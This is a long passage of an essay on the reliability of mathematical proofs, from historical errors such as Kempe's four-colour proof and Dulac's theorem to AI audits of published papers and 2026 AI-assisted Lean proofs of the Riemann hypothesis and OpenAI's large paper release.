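IUT offers no early check like those that encouraged readers of Apéry, de Branges and Perelman. Its first consequence for ordinary numbers is a bound that comes immediately after the disputed step and that people expect to hold anyway. Grothendieck's theory reproduced a theorem that Dwork had proved by other means, but IUT has not produced a result that was in doubt and that someone later confirmed independently.

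Other mathematicians also wrote their own accounts of the accepted proofs, including Apéry's and Perelman's. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), even the AI agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Mochizuki and his colleagues have written several surveys of IUT, but none has enabled a sceptical specialist to explain the disputed step to another.

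Authors and their critics also rarely disagree for so long. An anonymous mathematician on Woit's blog described finding eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over a decade. The authors typically thought for a couple of days that they had been misunderstood, then agreed there was a gap and spent a few months trying to fix it. One person's experience is limited evidence, but it fits what editors told Greiffenhagen about referees and authors.

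Three months after Mochizuki posted his papers, O'Neil argued that someone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. Mochizuki appeals to a similar principle against his critics, citing the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce theorems "only when they believe they are able to provide full details". He thinks Scholze and Stix failed to meet this standard when they asserted that their simplified version is relevant to his theory.

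He has a point about the strongest form of their claim. Anyone who says that no proof of this kind can work should be ready to defend that in detail. But someone who says only that a step lacks an adequate argument just needs to identify the step and explain why they are stuck there. Scholze and Stix have done this, and so has LANA. Whoever says the theorem is proved is then responsible for filling the gap. LANA has made that easier, because Mochizuki or Hoshi could now respond by proving (9-1), without first teaching anyone the rest of the theory.

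## How often unreadable or accepted proofs turn out to be wrong

LANA's statement (9-1) may still turn out to be true, but nobody knows how often someone fills a gap like that. A fair estimate has to count failed proofs as well as the famous successes, including some failed proofs that experts had accepted for decades.

### Kempe's two swaps

Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879. He considered a smallest map that needs five colours, as Appel and Haken did a century later. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, and Kempe handled the case of three or fewer by merging countries.

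Suppose that a country X has four neighbours and that you have coloured the rest of the map. The hard case is when the neighbours use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around X. The red neighbour and all the countries you can reach from it by passing only through red and blue ones form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. If the chain misses the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it turns the red neighbour blue, so X can be red. If the chain reaches the blue neighbour, it forms a ring with X that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts at the green neighbour then lets X be green.

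This argument is correct, but Kempe made a mistake in the case of five neighbours, coloured for example blue, red, green, yellow and red. When no single swap worked, he swapped red and yellow in a chain starting at one red neighbour, and red and green in a chain starting at the other, which left red free for X. Either swap is valid alone, but a yellow country in the first chain can border a green country in the second, and making both swaps turns both countries red.

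In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out that his map was not a counterexample to the theorem, because it can be coloured with four colours in another way. With five colours, a single swap is always enough, so Heawood could use Kempe's method to prove that five colours suffice.

No map needs five colours, so testing Kempe's conclusion could not have exposed the mistake in his proof. A reader had to test his method, which fails on some maps with only nine countries, and nobody seems to have done so for 11 years. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), Peter Tait published another wrong proof of the four-colour theorem in 1880, and it also stood for 11 years.

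### The Italian geometers

From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their colleagues in Italy classified algebraic surfaces, and much of their work is still standard. They often reasoned about a "general" figure and relied on intuition to notice the exceptions.

An older problem shows how this can go wrong. In 1848 Jakob Steiner asked how many conics (curves such as ellipses and hyperbolas) touch five given conics. Each condition is an equation of degree 6, which suggests 6⁵ = 7,776 solutions. But any straight line counted twice also satisfies all five equations, so they have infinitely many solutions. Michel Chasles found the correct answer, 3,264, in 1864.

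Severi claimed in 1946 that a surface defined by an equation of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are sharp points like the tip of a double cone. Later geometers built surfaces with more, and in 1996 Wolf Barth found one with 65, which is the maximum. Explicit examples like these disproved Severi's claim without anyone having to find the error in his proof.

Errors like this lasted because most of the school's results were right and the people best able to judge them shared the same intuition. The definitions were also loose enough that a critic could not always tell whether an exception refuted a theorem or fell outside it. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, lost confidence in the proofs while writing a survey of the subject published in 1935. He and André Weil then used modern algebra to build new foundations, which Grothendieck later replaced.

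### Dulac's expansions

In 1923, Henri Dulac claimed to prove that every system in which polynomials in two variables determine a moving point's velocity has only finitely many limit cycles. A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths next to it.

Dulac reduced the problem to showing that limit cycles cannot pile up against a loop made of special paths. A path that starts at distance x from the loop, on a short line drawn outwards from it, goes round and crosses the line again at distance P(x). The path is closed if P(x) = x. Dulac found a series that approximates P(x) ever more closely as x approaches zero. If the series differs from x, no path very close to the loop is closed. If the series is exactly x, he concluded that P(x) = x for every small x, so all nearby paths are closed and none is a limit cycle.

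That last step does not follow. The function

x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

has the same series, because e^(−1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x. But it equals x only when 1/x is a multiple of π, which gives infinitely many separate solutions near zero. Dulac had treated the series as if it determined the function, according to *Asymptotic Differential Algebra and Model Theory of Transseries* (2015).

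Yulij Ilyashenko noticed the gap in Dulac's proof in 1981, while lecturing on the problem 58 years after the proof appeared. He and Jean Écalle published separate repairs in 1991 and 1992, both much longer than the original proof. *Around Hilbert-Arnold Problem* calls them "incredibly complicated". *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018) describes Dulac's proof as right in principle and merely incomplete. That seems generous, since the missing part took two specialists years and was most of the difficulty.

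One of the repairs is now in doubt as well. *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"* (2024) gives an explicit counterexample to part of Ilyashenko's argument and describes limits within which the argument may still work. Later that year, Yeung (2024) used Ilyashenko's style of argument in *Natural levels in return maps of elementary polycycles* to prove a special case that was already known. If the gap is real, the general theorem depends on Écalle's proof alone until somebody fills it.

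### A counterexample the authors did not believe

In 1989 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, algebraic structures that record the paths in a space, the ways of deforming one path into another, the deformations between those, and so on. They claimed that a relatively rigid kind, in which some rules of combination hold exactly, can describe every space up to deformation. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that this kind cannot describe even an ordinary sphere.

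Until the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky believed that his theorem with Kapranov was right. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), he explained that they had already considered an objection similar to Simpson's and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had not shown which step of their proof was wrong, so outsiders could not tell whether the mistake was in the theorem or the counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations by then, and other mathematicians stopped using the result instead of challenging it.

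Critics of Mochizuki's proof have identified the step they doubt but have no counterexample to the conclusion, whereas Simpson had a counterexample but had not identified the faulty step. A counterexample is enough to refute a result, but authors who have checked their own proof will find it easier to suspect a mistake in the counterexample unless someone also shows them where their proof fails.

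Voevodsky had an earlier warning in 1999–2000, when he found that a key lemma in one of his main papers was wrong. He was lecturing on the paper, and Pierre Deligne was checking every step. Several groups had studied it in seminars since 1993 and used its results. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications. Voevodsky began to promote proof assistants, and he told Quanta Magazine (2015) that mathematics was in danger of "an accumulation of mistakes".

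### How mathematicians judge proofs

Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether an elementary argument is a proof. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement about its validity. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Participants who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

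Whether mathematicians agree depends on the argument, though. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. Opinions split over one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but the mathematicians strongly agreed about typical proofs by standard methods. This suggests that they share standards, but it is weaker evidence that their judgments are accurate, since readers also agreed that Kempe's flawed proof, which used ordinary reasoning, was valid.

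Mathematicians also use evidence other than a proof's steps. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) used interviews with nine mathematicians and other studies to identify three ways of reading a proof: going line by line, checking how its main parts fit together, and relying on others who have read it. Members of the same research group later argued that some mathematicians become highly convinced by examples or by an expert's word, and that some remain unsure after reading a proof.

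Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with referees suggest that refereeing limits the gaps that authors leave on purpose, but Kempe and Dulac did not know about the gaps in their proofs. Geist and colleagues found that many editors do not expect a referee to check every detail. If later readers rely on the referee, a hundred people can accept a theorem when only one or two have checked the difficult step.

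### Measured error rates

Nobody seems to have checked a large random sample of published proofs by hand, line by line, so there is no reliable error rate. AI systems have made rough estimates possible since 2025, but these estimates measure different things.

In one of the clearest studies, Tim Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics, had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on the arXiv preprint server and search for counterexamples. The model then verified each counterexample and graded how serious the problem was (summarised in Proofs and Prompts, *AI reviews are the new normal*, 2026).

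| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording literally wrong, intention clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The bottom row represents about 39 of the older papers and two of the newer ones. At the older rate, it would include about eight of the newer papers, so the drop is probably not just chance. Gehrunger thinks authors have begun to run AI checks before posting. He adds that some of the newer papers are partly AI-generated, and errors in such work may be harder for a model to detect.

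A search for counterexamples can find false theorems, but it misses faulty proofs of true ones. It would have missed the errors in Kempe's and Dulac's papers, because both theorems are true. The share of papers with a seriously flawed proof could therefore be well above 6%, although the model may have reported some errors that aren't in the papers.

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that its model Gemini 4 had translated into Lean. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, 1,109 papers, about 4% of the collection, carry a note that the AI had refuted a key result. One of them, a paper on Bayesian learning, assumed that a certain quantity always reaches its minimum. This assumption can fail because a function like e^(−x) gets as close to zero as you like without ever reaching it. Adding a condition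 repairs the paper.

The Czech news item *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* describes more serious cases. In one, a 2025 article in a refereed journal claims that certain averages approach 1, but the AI found an example in which their real part stays at one half. It repaired this step but couldn't repair other problems it found.

These refutations apply to the statements in the Lean code, which may not be what the authors meant. DeepMind warned that people need to check whether the two match, and it had not yet contacted the authors.

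The automated audit in *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history papers, but its conflicting figures show how unreliable such an audit can be. The rate for category theory is 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. The number of papers is over 37,000 in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, while the table adds up to 48,996.

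One of the audit's corrections of Leonhard Euler is wrong too. It gives the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, … as an example of "unbounded gaps", but neighbouring exponents never differ by more than 2. Outside mathematics, Durrett (2026, *In defense of astrophysics*) found that many of the 872 "major errors" in another AI audit were the AI's own mistakes.

A smaller test, in which a human checked the results, had better results. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to look for mistakes in a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own proof, though the theorem still seems to hold. He does not know what the AI missed. He notes that he can verify a specific objection in minutes, while certifying a whole paper might take weeks.

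Most mistakes in published papers are probably repairable. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described substantive errors in his own work and found that the first four left his papers' main messages intact.

### A worked example

Long proofs said to solve famous problems fail far more often, so none of these rates applies to them. Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of claimed solutions to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. By 2016 the list had 116 entries, some answering yes and others no, and experts had accepted none of them. If 2.5% of such claims were correct, a list of 116 would contain no correct ones about one time in twenty.

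The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration. In it, 200 of 10,000 lengthy claimed proofs of famous problems are correct, a base rate of 2%. Specialists with a strong record wrote 60% of the correct proofs and 3% of the wrong ones. Every correct proof passes a numerical test of some surprising intermediate claim, as do 20% of the wrong ones. A year of careful reading finds no error in any correct proof and misses the error in 10% of the wrong ones.

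| Evidence so far | Correct proofs left | Wrong proofs left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Known author | 120 | 294 | 29% |
| Passed the numerical test | 120 | 59 | 67% |
| A year of reading, no error found | 120 | 6 | 95% |

A proof by an unknown author that passes the same test and the same year of reading has only a 30% chance of being correct, because 80 correct proofs remain alongside 190 wrong ones. That is still far above the initial 0.8%, so such a proof deserves more readers.

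The result depends heavily on how demanding the checks were. If the numerical test covers only a conclusion that everyone already believes, nearly all the wrong proofs pass, and the share of correct proofs stays at 29%. If hardly anyone reads the proof during the year, so that 90% of errors survive, the last step raises the share only from 67% to 69%. Heegner's proof was roughly in this second situation for most of the 1950s.

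The calculation also treats each piece of evidence as independent, which is too optimistic because a strong specialist's wrong proof is likely to contain a subtle mistake that careful readers also miss. If 40% of such wrong proofs survived the year instead of 10%, the final share would be 84%. This kind of calculation would have made Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem look very safe.

### Quick filters

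Experts can't spend a year on each of 10,000 manuscripts, so they use shortcuts. In 2008, after people asked him about a preprint on a famous problem, Aaronson published a well-known list of shortcuts on his blog, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. He said that reading all such papers would leave him no time for anything else.

Some of his signs concern presentation. The paper is not typeset in TeX, the standard software for mathematics, or it spends pages on textbook material, becomes vague or dwells on philosophical implications. Others concern the argument. It starts with technicalities and no new idea, ignores earlier work, conflicts with a known impossibility result, would also prove a much stronger statement that may be false, or seems too weak for the problem.

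Several valid cases would have failed at least one of these tests:

- Ramanujan's letter to Hardy was handwritten, cited almost nothing and gave no argument at all.
- Heegner's method could easily have seemed too weak, since it ended with six solutions of a short equation.
- Apéry's lecture gave the audience a string of technical claims without explaining the idea behind them.
- De Branges surrounded his proof with operator theory that turned out to be unnecessary, and he claimed more than Bieberbach had conjectured.

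Perelman's preprints would have passed a filter for wrong proofs because they were typeset, built openly on Hamilton's work and began with a new idea that specialists could test. A filter that accepts Perelman's preprints but rejects Heegner's paper may still be worth using if it also rejects thousands of wrong papers, as long as people remember that a rejected paper has not been refuted.

Presentation is becoming a less useful sign of whether a proof is wrong. Aaronson estimated that the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but AI systems typeset wrong proofs as well as correct ones. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a test in which models failed on nearly all of ten research questions and produced long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong. Scientific American reports that in a later round the best system answered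 six or seven out of ten correctly, which makes readers less likely to suspect its remaining errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds that an expert may need a long time to find a fundamental mistake in a fluent paper.

Signs of error in the argument itself are more reliable because they test the mathematics. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P and NP are different. He argued that a logic puzzle called k-SAT is hard because of how its solutions are distributed. Ryan Williams and others objected that some much easier problems have similarly distributed solutions. For example, systems of linear equations in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0 can have widely scattered clusters of solutions, but ordinary elimination solves them quickly. If Deolalikar's argument would also prove these systems hard, it must contain an error.

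Neil Immerman found separate flaws in the logic of Deolalikar's paper. Experts agreed within days that the proof had failed, according to *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010). Norbert Blum's 2017 claim to have proved P≠NP also failed, because his method would have shown that a function known to be easy to compute was hard. Aaronson had said he would bet $200,000 against Blum's proof, according to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*.

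Objections of this kind can be mistaken too. Heegner's critics wrongly thought that his proof depended on an unproved conjecture. But an author can answer an objection to a specific argument, whereas there is no useful reply to the claim that most similar papers contain an error.

None of the ten signs would clearly have exposed the flawed proofs by Kempe, Dulac, or Kapranov and Voevodsky, who understood their problems, built on earlier work and had real ideas. Heawood, Ilyashenko and Simpson each found a specific case where the accepted argument or its conclusion failed.

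## AI proofs of 2026: the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 722 papers

Aaronson's ten signs were not much help in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by its AI models, fewer than half of them with Lean code. In mid-November mathematicians still did not know how many of the papers were correct. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude wrote entirely in Lean. Nobody could read it, but mathematicians knew within a day that it was correct. A 940-page human draft of a similar result, without any code, also appeared on 20 November.

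### What the Riemann hypothesis says

When s is a complex number with real part above 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend this function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other points have real part 1/2.

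These zeros determine how far the primes can stray from a regular pattern. There are about 2.2 billion billion primes below 10^20. The hypothesis implies that Gauss's estimate li(x) for that count is off by at most about 18 billion.

Alpöge's code also proves the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe separate classes of primes, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. This is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, though some people use that name for a much wider range of functions.

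### Four checks in a day

Alpöge published a four-page note and nearly 17.4 million lines of code, according to the news agency IANS (2026). The Chinese report *AI六周，人类十二年* (大皖新闻, 2026) says he and Claude found the proof in less than six weeks. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions about AI-written Lean code, which turned out to be a good plan for checking the proof.

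The first question, whether the Lean statement is the right one, was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the proof.

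The second question was whether the code compiled. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people soon reported the same result.

Andrew Sutherland, of MIT, then checked that the code proves the theorem as stated. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A trick like the one Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem would have shown up as a fourth axiom. He also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte, because an altered definition of the zeta function could have made the hypothesis trivial. Finally, a program took Mathlib's own statement, with no proof attached, and confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

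The last question was whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Sutherland ran several kernels and had these results by the evening:

| Kernel | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Lean's own, one file at a time | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
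| lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised its limit on computing steps |
| Older con-leche and con-ron | Gave no verdict, because they did not support one type of definition in the proof |

Two slower checks were still running when Sutherland last updated his page that day. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that con-leche, con-ron, Lean's official kernel and several other checkers had accepted the proof. The communities said they had "full confidence" in it. They had run these checks on an exported copy of the proof that contains no executable code, so any malicious instructions in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

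*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks on computers at the University of Waterloo, with the same outcome. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run their checks. This is not worrying, because the kernels checked the proof, not Claude. Sutherland also published the exported proof, which anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can test in a few minutes.

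Passing all four checks is strong enough evidence to outweigh the poor record of earlier claims. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. But if only one claimed proof in a thousand is correct, and one wrong proof in a million would pass all four checks, then a proof that passes has a 99.9% chance of being correct.

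Some people were not convinced. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a supposed refutation that appeared on the day of the release and spread widely on social media, even after the Lean communities' announcement. *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the blog Number 10, repeated a complaint that some intermediate definitions in the code are vacuous. Even if they are, the statement of the final theorem depends only on Mathlib's definitions. Anyone who thinks the proof fails must show which of the four checks was wrong.

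### How the argument works

According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked the proof and two other AI-assisted results announced the same day by how "digested" they were. The other two were a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids and a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as code. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, more than any one specialist is likely to know well.

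The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to count points on curves over finite fields, such as y² = x³ − x with arithmetic done on remainders after division by 5. The method uses repeated zeros of polynomials. For example, (x − 1)²(x − 2)²(x − 3)² has degree 6 and a zero repeated twice at each of the points 1, 2 and 3. In general, a polynomial of degree d that has a zero repeated m times at each of N points must satisfy mN ≤ d, so N is at most d/m. Constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point you want to count can therefore give a strong upper limit on the number of points.

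Repeated zeros are defined with derivatives, and one can't differentiate a whole number, so it is hard to find anything like a repeated zero among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude used long chains of theta lifts instead of derivatives. A theta lift is a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one more repetition of the zero.

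*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into three stages. The first is about sums over primes and their powers, such as

G(y) = [the sum of Λ(n)(y/n − 1) for n up to y] − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p, and zero otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the sum in brackets is 9.114 and G is 1.861. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is 1.838. At y = 10 the difference could therefore be as large as about 0.15, but it is only 0.02.

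A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave to G(y) whose height grows like y^0.6. To rule out such waves, Alpöge and Claude prove that certain combinations of sums like G never rise above

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for any x between Y and Y^(3/2), where ε can be as small as you like and Y can be arbitrarily large. The chains of theta lifts that they use for this have about √x links. With ε = 0.01 the bound grows like x^0.59, which is slower than x^0.6. An upper bound is enough because a wave that goes down also has to come up.

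The second stage turns this bound into a proof that no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. If s is one of the zeros that the hypothesis is about, so is 1 − s. If one of these zeros were to the left of the line, another would therefore be to the right, which the second stage rules out.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. The guide's makers extracted the second and third stages and checked them separately in Lean, assuming the bound from the first stage. A number theorist can therefore study how the hypothesis follows from the bound without knowing anything about theta lifts.

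### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and shorter than the 500,000 lines that Hales and his colleagues needed for the Kepler conjecture.

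Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed a stricter version of the earlier checks. In a run of about five hours, Lean's comparator tool confirmed the statements and all six kernels accepted the proof. Leonardo de Moura had worried that people could not keep rechecking proofs of many millions of lines with outside kernels. If other AI proofs shrink this much, that problem may largely go away.

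Sernau's version rewrites the original, so it does not show that there is another route to the theorem. It is also still code, and a specialist who worked through the 76,000 lines, as one conceivably could, would have to reconstruct the ideas behind them.

Rubinstein has started writing a readable account of the proof. He posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide explains the proof for the zeta function alone, in the style of traditional number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

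By the usual standard these are thirteen gaps, but readers have more reason than usual to expect that someone can fill them, because the conclusion is true and the Lean code contains a complete proof by the same route. But Lean has not checked Rubinstein's prose. If he or one of the AI models misstated a hypothesis, the written statement could be false even though the code is correct. Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version.

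The online map of the code shows how little people knew about its contents at first. The map's makers used a classifier to guess each file's field of mathematics, and its guesses agreed only about half the time with those of a language model that had read the files.

On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne explained the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge plans to write a proper paper once he can simplify the argument, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). He says he is still absorbing much of the mathematics.

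In earlier cases experts usually had to understand a proof before they could accept it, but here they accepted it first. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but players later studied it.

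### Masullo's draft

Alessandro Masullo had worked on his own proof for 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading the draft for months and giving Masullo detailed comments. Ravi Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that the draft was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year, improve the writing and show it to more experts before announcing anything. After Alpöge's release, Vakil posted the draft at once and asked people to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

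The draft covers a wider range of functions than Alpöge's code, so part of its conclusion would be new. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) outlines the argument. André Weil found a formula that links a sum over the primes to a sum over the zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes gave it a more geometric form, called a trace formula, but his version worked for only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tries to extend it to all primes by splitting a large calculation into pieces, one type for each way a number can relate to a given prime. He argues that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing, which leaves a case Connes had already solved.

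In the last step, Masullo measures distances between functions more coarsely than earlier authors did. In his setting, only zeros in a narrow strip next to the line with real part 1/2 can affect the formula. He then makes the strip as thin as he likes and concludes that there are no zeros to the right of the line. A sceptical reader might start here, because Masullo has to show that zeros outside the strip do not exist, rather than that they do not affect the formula.

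Within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps, according to 大皖新闻, so some of the reports may have been about those. IANS says Vakil acknowledged that the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. By 23 November Conrad was describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", as quoted by Number 10. That sounds like more than a few small gaps, but nobody has shown that the approach must fail.

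Masullo's draft had some of the best evidence an unpublished human proof can have. A respected specialist had studied it closely for months, was optimistic, and knew the author well enough to ask about anything unclear. Yet Sutherland's computer had checked every file of Alpöge's proof before Vakil's post went online. The long reading improved Masullo's draft and identified some of its gaps, but it could not give anyone as much confidence as the computer check.

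The draft also shows how AI changes the reading of human proofs. Someone who had spent a year on the 940 pages might easily have missed a problem on one of them, while several models can read the whole text in hours. The models raise false alarms and miss errors, but a mathematician with a long draft now has little reason to skip such a check before showing it to colleagues.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

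Human experts understood one result in OpenAI's October release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, much more quickly. It says that, for some number θ below 1, the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than θ. The full Riemann hypothesis says that θ can be 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

Any θ below 1 limits the error in Gauss's estimate for the number of primes below x to roughly x^θ, apart from smaller factors. If θ were 0.9, for example, the error for x = 10^100 would be at most about 10^90, compared with about 10^50 under the full hypothesis. This limit is far weaker, but many applications need only an error smaller than x by some fixed power. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences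 follow from this weaker version.

By 19 October, 13 days after the release, number theorists had worked through the proof well enough to start explaining it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", whereas number theorists had expected a proof to need new concepts. Some of the techniques were his and Radziwiłł's own, so the people best able to read the proof had helped to invent its methods. By contrast, hardly any of Heegner's readers knew the theory he was using.

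Tao called the result the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", according to TechSpot. He predicted that people and AI working together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved it within weeks of OpenAI's release.

The full Riemann hypothesis implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so nobody now needs the October proof to know that the weaker result is true. The proof is still valuable because people can follow it. If someone finds a simple way to extend it to θ = 1/2, number theorists may teach the extended proof instead of Alpöge's.

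### OpenAI's 722 papers

The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, in 722 papers on mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to an article that Torres summarises, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude repeatedly over months.

Three days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign. None of the three had Lean code. The withdrawals, 0.4% of the 722 papers, do not give the error rate, because specialists had carefully read only a small part of the release by then.

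At first, 42% of the papers came with Lean code, and by mid-November about 45% did. Writing on Xena, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and estimated that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960. The conjecture is that, for two related rings, a certain measure of how singular a ring is cannot be lower for the larger ring than for the smaller. The main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is not the full conjecture, though Buzzard calls it impressive in its own right.

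OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that it released the papers before all the formal proofs were finished, and included whatever existed. Still, a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a title could reasonably misunderstand what Lean has checked. Johan Commelin, who led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, told Quanta Magazine that some of the code appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers, though he had not confirmed this himself.

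By 12 November nobody had systematically checked the release against Buzzard's four questions. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail. The Riemann proof, an even larger AI proof, passed without difficulty, which suggests that he is right about the code. But the mismatches he had already found were in the statements, which computers cannot check on their own.

The papers without code were much harder to judge. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, looked at several in his field and thought they were "far from constituting in of themselves a proof". They were too vague for him to tell what the argument was supposed to be, so he could not point to a particular mistake, whereas even Mochizuki's critics had been able to say where they got stuck.

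Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics, who helped discover a flat tile that covers the plane only in patterns that never repeat, had a milder complaint. OpenAI's release included a paper on a similar three-dimensional tile. He found new ideas in the paper and thought it was correct, but "unnecessarily difficult to read" and far from publishable. He guessed that the rest of the release was much the same.

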